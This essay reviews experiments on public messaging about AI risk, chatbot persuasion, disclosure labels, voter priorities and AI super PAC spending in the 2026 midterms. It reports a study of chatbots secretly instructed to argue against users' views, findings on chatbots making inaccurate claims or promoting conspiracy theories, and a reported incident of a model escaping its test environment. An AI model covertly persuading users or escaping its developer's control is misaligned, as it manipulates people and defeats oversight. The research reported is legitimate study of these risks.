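The largest experiment on support for government action tested messages about jobs. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa et al., 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Participants were randomly assigned to read one of three statements by a fictitious politician, or none. In the pessimistic statement, the politician warned that automation and AI would reduce jobs and worsen working conditions, and promised to protect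 workers. In the optimistic one, the politician predicted new jobs and promised to promote the technology. The third statement balanced the two.

Among people who read no statement, 64% thought that politicians should intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. But greater support for intervention did not reliably lead to greater support for a particular law. When people chose from a list of policies, all three statements slightly increased support for constraints on big technology companies, by similar amounts. A group that judged the statements by their effect on general support for intervention would choose the pessimistic one, although it increased support for these constraints little more than the others did.

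Beliefs are also easier to change than policy views. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans a text about AI's environmental benefits, a text about its energy use, or no text. The energy-use text lowered people's view of AI's environmental impact by 29.4 points on a scale from −100 to 100. It raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by only 5.4 points on a scale of the same length, and this increase, like some of the policy results from Miami, is significant only on a one-sided test. The benefits text lowered that support by 4.2 points, which was not statistically significant.

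Opinion changed more when people were told about a specific harm and asked about a specific remedy. *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 993 American parents of teenagers. The researchers told all the parents that AI helps students with writing while they use it. They also told a random half that students who had used AI for a semester later scored nearly 20% lower in quantitative reasoning when they had to work without it. In that half, 57% said they would prefer that no student be allowed to use AI tools, compared with 44% of the others.

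The same parents were willing to pay just as much for an AI subscription for their own child. They seem to have feared that their child would fall behind classmates who used it, and a general ban would remove that fear. Advocates should therefore not assume that people who use AI, or buy it for their children, will oppose restrictions on it.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments on messages about extinction. In 2024, the researchers showed each participant in the United States and Britain five headlines about catastrophic risks, five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, five about benefits, or none. The catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. On a ten-point scale, the increase was no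 longer significant after the researchers corrected for testing multiple hypotheses.

| Experiment | People | Subject of the message | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battiston and colleagues | 11,418 | Job losses | Wants politicians to intervene | 6.7 percentage points |
| Brodeur and colleagues | 2,142 | Energy use | Support for environmental regulation of AI companies, −100 to 100 | 5.4 scale points |
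| Bursztyn and colleagues | 993 | Harm to learning | Prefers that no student be allowed to use AI | 13 percentage points |
| Hoes and Gilardi, first and third experiments | 7,800 | Catastrophic risks | Belief that AI could cause them, 1 to 5 | 0.25 to 0.28 scale points |

Each of these four experiments measured a different outcome, so their effects can't be used to rank the messages. A ban in schools is also very different from licensing or pre-release testing of frontier models, and none of the experiments reports an effect on support for either.

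### Whether the effects last or lead to action

Battiston and colleagues also asked people whether they would sign an optimistic, a pessimistic or a balanced petition on Change.org. Among people shown no statement, 45% were willing to sign one of the three. The optimistic statement reduced that share by 3.0 percentage points and the balanced statement by 3.5. The pessimistic statement had no significant effect.

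The researchers conclude that politicising AI reduces mobilisation. The results for two of the statements support this, but an AI safety group would be more likely to use something like the third, which increased demand for intervention and barely changed willingness to sign. As with the climate emails, a message that persuades people may not get them to act. Stated willingness was also a poor guide to behaviour. Only about 3% of the sample went on to sign on the website, and the researchers could not tell which statement those people had read.

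About two months later, Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants again and found no remaining differences between the groups. This fits the rapid decay of television advertising's effects. But with only about 750 people per group, the follow-up would probably have detected effects as large as the original ones and could easily have missed effects half that size. Donald Trump's election and the fall of the German government also came between the two surveys and may have masked any remaining effects.

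### Catastrophe or present harms

People who work on AI safety have argued for years about whether to talk to the public about extinction or about harms closer to everyday life. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for everyday harms. It argues that extinction is a poor subject because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate how fast exponential growth is, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. News stories about teenagers who died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots have none of these drawbacks, and online searches for "AI regulation" rose when those stories appeared.

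Trippenbach and colleagues wrote 18 short messages on six themes and showed them to 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four of the messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about extinction came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups.

This method shows which messages people prefer, but not whether any of them works. Everyone saw messages on many themes, so there is no control group. People had to choose a worst message each time, so some message would finish last even if all 18 would have increased support for regulation. People may also misjudge what persuades them, as some voters did after a deep canvass.

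Hoes and Gilardi's results count against part of the psychological argument. If people shut out messages about extinction, the headlines should not have changed their beliefs about AI, but they did. However, the article gives results only for beliefs, and people can believe that a catastrophe is possible without being willing to sign a petition about it.

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, published a more direct test in March 2026. Its funding proposal, Manifund's *how to mobilize people on ai risk experimental message testing*, planned to randomise which harm people read about and to measure both intentions and actions, such as signing a petition. In the finished trial, with 3,467 British adults, environmental harm ranked highest on an index of willingness to act, with a score of 100. Job losses scored 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction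 14. These scores rank the harms but don't measure how many more people each one would bring to a campaign. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, but this figure combines all the harms.

Extinction came last in both studies, which used different methods in different countries, so the finding is more credible. The results are less consistent on what should come first. Jobs came first in the American test, which had no environmental messages, but well behind the environment in the British trial. The ranking also depends on what researchers ask. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, a report on a protest in London, mentions other Social Change Lab research in which autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make people see AI as a threat, but that may not make them the best issue for getting people to act.

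Other critics of extinction messages object that talk of a speculative catastrophe distracts people from harms that are already happening. Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments to test this and found no consistent sign of it. In the second experiment, the catastrophic headlines lowered people's ratings of how serious present harms would be by 0.42 points out of ten, but this was borderline significant after correction and did not recur in the third. Participants worried more about present harms than about extinction whichever headlines they saw. The experiments don't rule out that one subject displaces another in a legislature, which has limited time, whereas people answering a survey can rate all their worries higher at once.

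### Whether support carries over to a different law

The main objection to leading with everyday harms is that it may win support for the wrong law. Leicht argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that people favour regulating AI for very different reasons, and that the AI safety field's arguments are not the main one. Someone angry about a data centre's water use wants limits on data centres, and a parent worried about homework wants AI out of the classroom. Neither has an obvious reason to care whether a developer tests its next model for dangerous capabilities.

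The experiments give this objection some support. The message about learning increased support for a ban in schools, and the one about energy increased support for environmental rules. Battiston and colleagues found that pessimistic and optimistic statements about jobs led to clearly different levels of support for a robot tax, but to similar levels of support for constraints on big technology companies. Trippenbach and colleagues expect everyday concerns to make AI a bigger political issue, which would create demand for broader safeguards. It is plausible that making AI a bigger issue would create this demand, but their message test did not examine whether it does.

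Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, found some evidence on the other side. They asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI. They randomly varied whether each proposal put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies would be in charge, and whether the rules would be national or international. Participants chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. The gap was about the same for AI in the workplace, in policing and in war.

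If people apply one general preference for safety to all three uses, concern about one might well carry over to another. People who saw AI as riskier also had a stronger preference for safety. But the experiment varied the laws, not the messages, so it cannot show whether making someone more worried about jobs would make them favour a law on frontier models.

A fairly simple experiment could settle the matter by randomly assigning people to a message about jobs, children or catastrophe, or to no message, and then asking everyone about the same provision, such as independent testing before a model's release. If the messages about jobs and children raised support for testing as much as the one about catastrophe did, the objection would be much weaker. Bottan and Preuss (2026), in *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, registered a trial that covers part of this. They planned to show 1,500 people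 one of three videos, about technology that replaces workers, technology that helps them, or an unrelated subject, and then measure support for regulating AI.

Until someone runs the full comparison, the safest message for an AI safety group is probably one about a present harm that its own bill would address. For example, a bill that requires companies to report serious incidents could cover both a chatbot that encouraged a child to self-harm and a model that escaped its developer's control. A story about the child would be an argument for that bill, but a much weaker one for a bill that covered only catastrophic risks.

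### What focus groups and before-and-after surveys cannot show

Much of the advice advocates receive about AI messages comes from research with no control group. A recent example is Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). In a dial test, people in a focus group turn a dial to show how they feel about a script as they listen to it. Engagious held two rounds in July and August 2026, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

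The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, to make catastrophic risks believable. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of a recent incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked into other systems. Engagious reports that this account had "a sizable persuasive effect" and that participants no longer dismissed future dangers as scaremongering.

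The story may well be persuasive, but the sessions cannot show it, for several reasons:

- Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time. It dropped a claim that AI makes people dumber, added one that AI is dehumanising, and openly acknowledged that the risks sound like science fiction.
- More details of the incident became public between the two rounds, so the news itself may have changed the mood.
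- The people who came in August may have been easier to convince than those who came in July.
- Participants in a focus group hear one another, so one confident speaker can sway the room.

Engagious doesn't report how many people participated or how large the effect was. To find out what the story adds, a researcher would randomly assign a large number of people to the script with the executives' warnings, the same script with the incident, or no script, and keep everything else the same.

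Focus groups are more useful for finding out what to test. Some conservative men in these sessions worried that nothing would hold China back if the United States regulated itself, which advocates would want to know before writing an advertisement. Participants in the first round supported six specific policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If a randomised study confirmed that, advocates might not need to persuade people about extinction risk.

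Before-and-after surveys have a similar weakness. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people at a Harvard event. Without a comparable group who stayed away, it cannot show how much of any change in opinion the event caused. Advocates can learn even less about persuasion from polls. The same article cites a 2023 poll in which 70% of American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but the poll cannot show whether the statement changed anyone's mind.

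Randomised studies can also contain before-and-after results, which readers can easily mistake for randomised comparisons. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans a packet of articles about catastrophic risks from AI. After reading it, the participants viewed AI's effect on society more negatively than before and had less confidence that testing can make AI systems safe. The evidence was inconclusive on whether they became more afraid of losing control of AI.

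Hou and colleagues assigned the packet at random, but for this result they compared readers' answers only with the same readers' earlier answers. They also asked different questions about testing before and after, always in the same order, so some of the drop may come from the questions. The result still deserves a proper experiment because many AI bills rely on tests before release, and a message that convinces people that AI is too dangerous to test reliably could weaken the case for those bills.

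### Why testing beats rules of thumb

Advocates often choose messages by rules of thumb, such as using a scientist as the messenger. These rules have had little effect in the experiments on AI. Brodeur and colleagues attributed their texts to either a scientist or a journalist and found almost no difference. In the randomised part of their study, Hou and colleagues had 718 people read about AI in language that either did or did not describe it as human-like. The wording made little or no difference to most of the opinions they measured.

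Theme averages are not fully reliable either. Trippenbach and colleagues tested three mental-health messages, and one did badly enough to pull down the theme's average. It described a chatbot that was "a good therapist" until it made the speaker doubt reality. Without that message, mental health would have scored in the middle.

Political campaigns have the same difficulty on a much larger scale. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (2024), by Hewitt and colleagues, analysed the 617 advertisements mentioned earlier, which campaigns had tested through the company Swayable. The advertisements moved people by an average of 2.3, 1.2 and 0.8 percentage points in the three election contexts studied. After allowing for chance, the standard deviation of the effects was about half the average. None of the common theories of persuasion that Hewitt and colleagues checked reliably predicted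 which advertisements would do best, and features that helped in one context often did not help in another.

Advertisements vary in how well they work, and nobody can predict which will work best, so a campaign can find the better ones only by testing them. Testing would be unnecessary if all advertisements worked equally well or if a theory could pick the best ones.

A calculation shows how much a group could gain. Suppose it has made five advertisements, whose true effects come from a bell curve with an average of 1.2 points and a standard deviation of 0.6. It tests all five and airs the winner. On average, the true effect of the winner is

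1.2 + 1.16 × 0.6² ÷ √(0.6² + s²)

Here s is the standard error of each advertisement's result, or how far chance typically moves it. The number 1.16 is how many standard deviations above average the best of five results usually falls. If the public splits evenly on a yes-or-no question, s is 50 percentage points divided by the square root of the number of people who see each advertisement.

| People who see each advertisement in the test | Standard error, in points | Average true effect of the winner, in points | Gain over choosing at random |
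|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 1.20 | |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 1.45 | 21% |
| 7,000 | 0.6 | 1.69 | 41% |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.90 | 58% |

Even the small test is worth its cost if the group has a large enough airtime budget. If testing took 10% of the budget, the group could buy only 90% as much advertising, but it would achieve about 9% more persuasion in total with 1,000 people per advertisement (0.9 × 1.45 = 1.30, against 1.20) and about 27% more with 7,000. Hewitt and colleagues estimate that a campaign could justify spending more than 10% of its media budget on tests.

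In the small test, the winning advertisement would on average appear to have an effect of about 3.2 points, more than twice its true effect, because an advertisement usually wins partly by chance. A group that plans its campaign around the measured figure will therefore expect too large an effect. It can avoid this by testing the winner again on new people and using only the second result.

All of this assumes that the advertisement that performs best in a survey would also perform best on television or online. That is more likely when the advertisements being compared have the same length and format than when one is a video and the other a leaflet. As in a test of canvassing, the group should measure support for the provision it wants as well as people's worry about AI.

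Testing benefits a campaign more when it has more to spend on advertising afterwards. A test of five advertisements with 7,000 viewers each needs 35,000 people, plus a control group if the campaign wants to measure the size of the effect. The test costs the same whether the campaign then spends $100,000 or $10 million on airtime. AI companies that oppose a bill can run the same tests, and if they buy more advertising, they will gain more from each improvement they find. A small group can reduce its costs by testing fewer messages and sharing results with allies. It can also ask people's opinions before they see the advertisement, which makes the comparison more precise, so the test needs fewer people.

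## Persuasion by AI chatbots in surveys and in daily life

In survey experiments, a conversation with an AI chatbot often changes opinion more than a short text does. The chatbot can answer objections and keep supplying arguments for as long as the person stays. But in these experiments, the researchers choose the political subject and pay people to discuss it. A field experiment from November 2026 found a far smaller effect when people used a chatbot for their own purposes.

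### What makes chatbots persuasive in surveys

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of what makes chatbots persuasive. It tested 19 AI models on 76,977 British adults, across 707 political issues. The models argued for an assigned position in typed conversations that lasted about nine minutes. On average, they moved people 9.4 points on a 100-point scale of agreement, compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. For one model, GPT-4o, about 40% of the effect remained a month later.

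The researchers also measured how much different changes to the chatbot added to its effect.

| Change | Gain, in scale points |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.5 |
| Choosing each reply with a second model trained to predict persuasion (open models) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| A model built with ten times the computing power | 1.6 |
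| Information about the person | 0.4 |

Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added the least to persuasion. The amount of information the chatbot supplied mattered more, and each extra checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. Telling the model to imitate deep canvassing worked less well than telling it to be as persuasive as it could.

Telling a model to use facts does not always make it more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) gave four models this instruction in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. It made three of them slightly more persuasive but reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17 percentage points to 13.

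Chatbots also made more errors when they gave more information. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But the false claims don't seem to be why it persuaded people, since telling another model to invent facts made that model less accurate and no more persuasive.

AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers in the 18,978 conversations that Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. After coaching, the human experts could tie with an AI only when it had to write at human speed and length.

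### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what a persuasive chatbot does when people choose what to talk about. They built a chatbot with the usual features, such as web search and voice, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, when people had got used to it, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups:

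- For 1,422 people, the chatbot had a secret instruction to argue against their own view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. It could add a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, when the subject fitted naturally.
- For 1,106 people, the chatbot had no such instruction.
- Another 632 people used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks. Then, during the final survey, they had one conversation with a chatbot that argued directly against their view of basic income.

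Participants earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations. Velez and his co-authors chose basic income because few people have firm views on it and because it relates to jobs and money, which people often ask chatbots about. Even so, after five weeks only a third of the first group had come across the topic. The researchers then gave all three groups a news story and some suggested questions about the economy. By the end, the chatbot had mentioned basic income to 60% of the first group.

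Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (95% interval about 0 to 0.07), while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41). On a yes-or-no version of a question about paying every adult $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion had an effect of about 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) and the open conversation had an effect of about 21 points (17 to 25).

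### Why the effect was ten times smaller

An obvious explanation is that 40% of the first group never encountered the subject. The division used earlier for canvassing shows how much this matters:

effect on those reached = 0.034 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 0.057 standard deviations

That is still only about a sixth of 0.36. Low exposure would explain the whole gap only if the chatbot had reached about 9% of the group (0.034 ÷ 0.36 ≈ 0.09).

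The calculation assumes that the secret instruction did not affect people to whom the chatbot never mentioned basic income (the exclusion restriction). This could be wrong if, for example, the instruction also changed how the chatbot discussed taxes. But if such changes moved people in the intended direction, the effect on those who did hear about basic income would be even smaller than 0.057. The conclusion would fail only if those who did not hear about it had moved a long way in the opposite direction, by almost half a standard deviation.

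In a stricter calculation, Velez and colleagues counted only conversations in which the chatbot argued its assigned side, because it sometimes mentioned basic income without doing so.

| Estimate | Effect, in standard deviations | Share of the open conversation's effect |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone assigned to hidden persuasion | 0.034 | 9% |
| Divided by the 60% who met the subject | 0.057 | 16% |
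| Divided by the 51-point rise in people who received the intended argument | 0.068 | 19% |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 100% |

Weak arguments probably explain much of the remaining gap. In a typical hidden attempt, the sentences that named basic income totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. If persuasion depends on information, a brief aside should have little effect.

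Decay probably matters too, because the open conversation took place minutes before the final questions, while a hidden argument might have come weeks earlier. Among people who had given the chatbot an opening in the last 24 hours, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14, which is higher than 0.068, consistent with decay, but well below 0.36. The comparison is only suggestive, because these people selected themselves by what they talked about.

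The models themselves could persuade people. In a separate survey experiment, the two models behind the chatbot moved opinion on basic income by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations. In another test on the same platform, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that secretly favoured it. The conversations moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

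A company that wanted a larger effect could make its chatbot argue more often or at greater length, but users would be more likely to notice. Even the restrained version made people rate the chatbot as slightly more biased and made them slightly less willing to keep using it. The company could also train its model to persuade, which this experiment did not test. If a chatbot with 100 million users shifted opinion on AI regulation by even 1 point, a million people would change sides, although the experiment can't rule out that the true shift is zero.

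### Attention as the scarce input

An advocacy group has no such audience, so it must first persuade people to talk to its chatbot. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, measured how hard this is by buying advertisements on Meta that offered people $1 to talk to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 users who saw the offer, only 73 made at least two statements to the chatbot. By comparison, Down Home's canvassers got a conversation at about one door in eight.

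The number of people whom a chatbot campaign persuades is

people persuaded = people who see the invitation × share who talk × effect per conversation

With 100,000 viewers, a 0.9% response and a lasting effect of 5 percentage points, the group gains

100,000 × 0.009 × 0.05 = 45 supporters

In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, a chatbot using the best combination of methods was an estimated 69% more persuasive than the average chatbot. An improvement of that size would raise the total from 45 to 76, while doubling the share who talk would raise it to 90. Tappin (2025), in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, makes the same argument about digital content in general, because some content reaches hundreds of times more people than is typical but hardly any is hundreds of times more persuasive.

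Chen and colleagues estimated that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, against $100 for video advertisements. They reached these figures by assuming that the chatbot would be as persuasive in real life as in their survey, but that an advertisement would keep only 1% of its survey effect. The 1% was the lowest guess among 12 experts, and the median guess was 14%. With the median, the advertisements would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbot.

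CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that some campaigns nevertheless experimented with AI text messages before the 2026 midterm elections, mostly to hear from voters and sometimes to persuade them. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the large effects found in studies have not appeared in the real world. This argument fits the evidence on attention, although a shift of a point or two would be hard to see without an experiment.

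The people an AI safety group can reach most easily are probably those who already read its emails. Most of them agree with the group, so a chatbot could change few minds and would be more useful for getting them to act.

### Changing minds and collecting signatures

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments that randomly assigned 14,779 British adults to talk with a chatbot about one of several real petitions or about a neutral subject. The petitions covered causes such as electoral reform, child poverty and the treatment of pigs. To count as a signer, a person had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organisation.

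The conversations had large effects on real behaviour, raising signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. But the versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most were not the ones that collected the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. With so few versions, a moderate correlation could have gone undetected, so the safest reading is that an effect on opinion is a poor guide to an effect on signing.

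In the second experiment, giving people facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinion but the worst for getting signatures.

| Strategy | Gain in signing, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All strategies, with the chatbot free to choose | 23.7 |
| Helping the person plan when and how to act | 21.2 |
| Asking for a series of growing commitments | 20.6 |
| Facts about the issue | 16.2 |

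A group that picked its message by testing effects on opinions would probably have chosen facts. It would then have gained 162 signatures per 1,000 conversations, instead of 237 with planning. The success of planning also fits the Pennsylvania experiment on voting plans.

The two effects also came from different people. Opinions moved mainly among those who did not already support the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who did. This was an exploratory analysis, but it matches the distinction between persuasion and mobilisation. (The researchers checked whether the opinion scale simply ran out of room for supporters, and found that this did not explain the pattern.)

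An AI safety group that wants calls to a senator's office should therefore test whether its messages produce calls from people who already support the bill. The effects would probably be smaller than these, because the participants were paid to take part, the petition was a click away, and phoning a stranger takes more nerve than typing an email address.

### Should groups worried about AI use it to persuade?

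Some AI safety groups warn that advanced AI could manipulate the public, so they have a particular reason to ask whether they should use chatbots to persuade. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which gets around their judgement by deceiving them. On this view, a chatbot that offers accurate reasons to someone who chose to talk to it is no worse than a leaflet, and it can also answer questions.

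Supporters can add that if a small group refused to use persuasive chatbots, AI companies and their allies could still use them, and the group would be left with doorstep conversations at perhaps $830 per new supporter. The group also cannot assume that people will reach accurate beliefs without help. In four experiments with 3,996 Americans, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found that chatbots could substantially raise belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it (*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, 2026).

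The best argument against using chatbots for advocacy is that people may be able to check a chatbot's reasons only in theory. Its advantage over human experts seems to come from how much information it produces, and nobody can check 25 claims during a nine-minute chat. In the most persuasive versions that Hackenburg and colleagues tested in 2025, nearly 30% of the claims were inaccurate. A group can reduce this problem by instructing its chatbot to use only accurate information. Costello and colleagues found that this instruction made chatbots much worse at promoting conspiracy theories, so it mainly hinders groups whose case is false. But it doesn't stop a chatbot from presenting only the true facts that favor its side.

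Critics may also object that the group would help make automated persuasion normal. If it did, the companies that own popular chatbots would gain more than the group, since they already have the public's attention. No experiment described here tests this prediction about how others would behave.

Whether disclosure settles the matter depends on what the group discloses. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a policy message written by AI. The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average, and the effect did not differ significantly whether the label named an AI, a human expert or nobody.

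In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy.

| What people were told | Average shift in opinion, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.6 |
| That the content was AI-generated | 13.1 |
| The same, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 |

The label probably failed because at least 98% of people in every group already knew they were talking to an AI. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers to tell people when they are dealing with an AI. An advocacy group could comply without losing any influence, so complying does little to answer the ethical objection.

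Disclosing the chatbot's aim halved its effect. It also made people judge the campaign's methods as less acceptable and support stronger penalties against it. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, found a similar 48% reduction from a short warning that chatbots can be set up to persuade.

People who have been warned may discount good arguments along with bad ones, so these results don't prove that half of a chatbot's influence is manipulation. The British disclosure also revealed that the chatbot had been instructed to hide its purpose, which would make most people suspicious. A group that is open about its purpose might lose less influence, but no one has tested this. Until someone does, such a group should expect about half the effects reported from chatbots that concealed their purpose.

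A reasonable standard is that a group should use a chatbot only in ways it would be willing to explain to the person beforehand. This rules out persuading strangers with a chatbot that hides its sponsor and purpose, but it clearly allows helping a supporter plan a call to a legislator. In the petition experiment, planning worked nearly as well as the combined strategy, which could also draw on moral outrage and fear of regret, so a group would lose few signatures by leaving those appeals out.

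## Whether concern about AI decides votes

Most Americans already tell pollsters they want rules for advanced AI. A group seeking legislation may therefore gain more from raising AI's issue priority (the weight people give it when they vote) than from persuading more people to agree.

Suppose a voter wants strict rules for AI developers and lower energy bills, but cares five times as much about the bills. If one candidate shares her view on AI and the other has a better plan for bills, she will vote for the second. An advertisement that explains why AI needs regulating can't change her vote, because she already agrees with it. She would switch only if AI came to matter more to her than her bills, or if she stopped seeing a difference between the candidates on energy.

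### Agreement and priority in the polls

In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters, 78% preferred mandatory safety and security standards for the most advanced models, and 8% preferred no regulation (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). The institute is an advocacy group that favours regulation, though it describes its research as independent, and its wording may have raised support for the standards. It described them as preventing the use of AI to create bioweapons, and the alternative as leaving users solely responsible for anything illegal. When the institute asked about federal oversight in seven other ways, support ranged from 59% to 71%.

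Verasight, a survey company, sponsored its own poll of 1,690 adults in the same month and found even more support. In *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 89% favoured independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and 80% favoured letting the federal government block a risky one. The two polls are closer than they look because Verasight's results on independent review have no "not sure" category. The AI Policy Institute found 71% for mandatory testing before release, 13% against and the rest unsure. Excluding those who were unsure, support would be 85%.

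Many of these opinions are probably not based on much thought. When Verasight asked whether people trusted the government or the AI company Anthropic more to judge a model's safety, 56% said they didn't know enough about the situation to have an opinion.

AI ranks much lower when pollsters ask what matters in an election. The AP-NORC Center, a general pollster run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, surveyed 1,119 adults between 8 and 12 October. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that 35% named AI among the most important issues in their vote, while 85% named the economy, 84% the cost of living, 69% health care and 64% the war with Iran. *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (Sanders and Catalini, 2026) reports from the same poll that about 4 in 10 registered voters wanted new AI laws to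 be a high priority for Congress, half as many as said the same of lowering living costs.

Even 35% overstates how many votes AI could decide, because people could call several issues important. The five figures add up to 337%, so people named more than three issues on average. Fewer people choose AI when they can pick only a few issues. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) reports a survey in which senior congressional staff picked the three issues they thought would matter most to voters. Only 6% picked AI or data centres, while 93% picked inflation and the cost of living. The staff were guessing what voters care about, but they advise the legislators an AI safety group wants to persuade.

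Advocates can easily assume that voters who support an AI policy also prioritize it. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety*, reports that most of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter AI rules even if the United States might lose its lead over China. But the poll, by Change Research, asked them to choose between two goals for AI policy, so it did not measure how much they care about AI compared with issues such as health care. Similarly, 74% of the AI Policy Institute's sample expected AI to become a more important political issue, but that does not show that AI would affect their own votes.

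An issue with low priority can still decide a close race. The share of voters who switch candidates because of AI is roughly

share who switch = share who give AI high priority × share of them who see a difference between the candidates × share of those who would otherwise have voted for the other candidate and now change sides

Suppose 35% of voters give AI high priority, half of them see a difference between the candidates on it, and 5% of that half change sides. Then 0.35 × 0.5 × 0.05, or about 0.9%, of voters switch. If they all switched in the same direction, the margin would move by about 1.8 points. Only the 35% comes from a poll; the other two numbers are invented.

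A researcher could estimate the missing numbers by asking people to choose between pairs of hypothetical candidates and randomly varying each candidate's party, position on AI and positions on other issues. Lundgren and Tallberg used this method to compare proposed AI laws. Used with candidates, it would show how many people would choose someone from the other party because of AI, although real voters often don't know where candidates stand on it.

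### Money in the 2026 midterms

Groups on both sides of the AI debate spent heavily on the 2026 elections through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, puts the total at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its donors include Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

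Published totals differ because they cover different spending. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives $50.7 million, which covers only the two main networks' spending in primaries. The roughly $28 million it omits includes spending on the general election, where Leading the Future spent about $10 million, and spending by smaller AI groups. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives $250 million, of which $170 million was cryptocurrency money. That leaves about $80 million for AI, which matches Stan's figure because Stan took it from White's tracker.

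The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Bores ran in the June Democratic primary for the state's 12th Congressional District. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to Stan. Sledge gives a slightly lower total for the race, $21.3 million. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

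Bores might have lost by more without the money spent for him, and Lasher might have won without the attacks, so this result doesn't show whether either worked. Public First may also have spent so much because Bores was already in trouble, in which case heavy spending would accompany defeat even if it helped him. Voters who cared about AI safety could choose either man, so Bores's defeat was not a vote against it. Experiments suggest that campaign contact can persuade primary voters, but they can't show what it did in this race.

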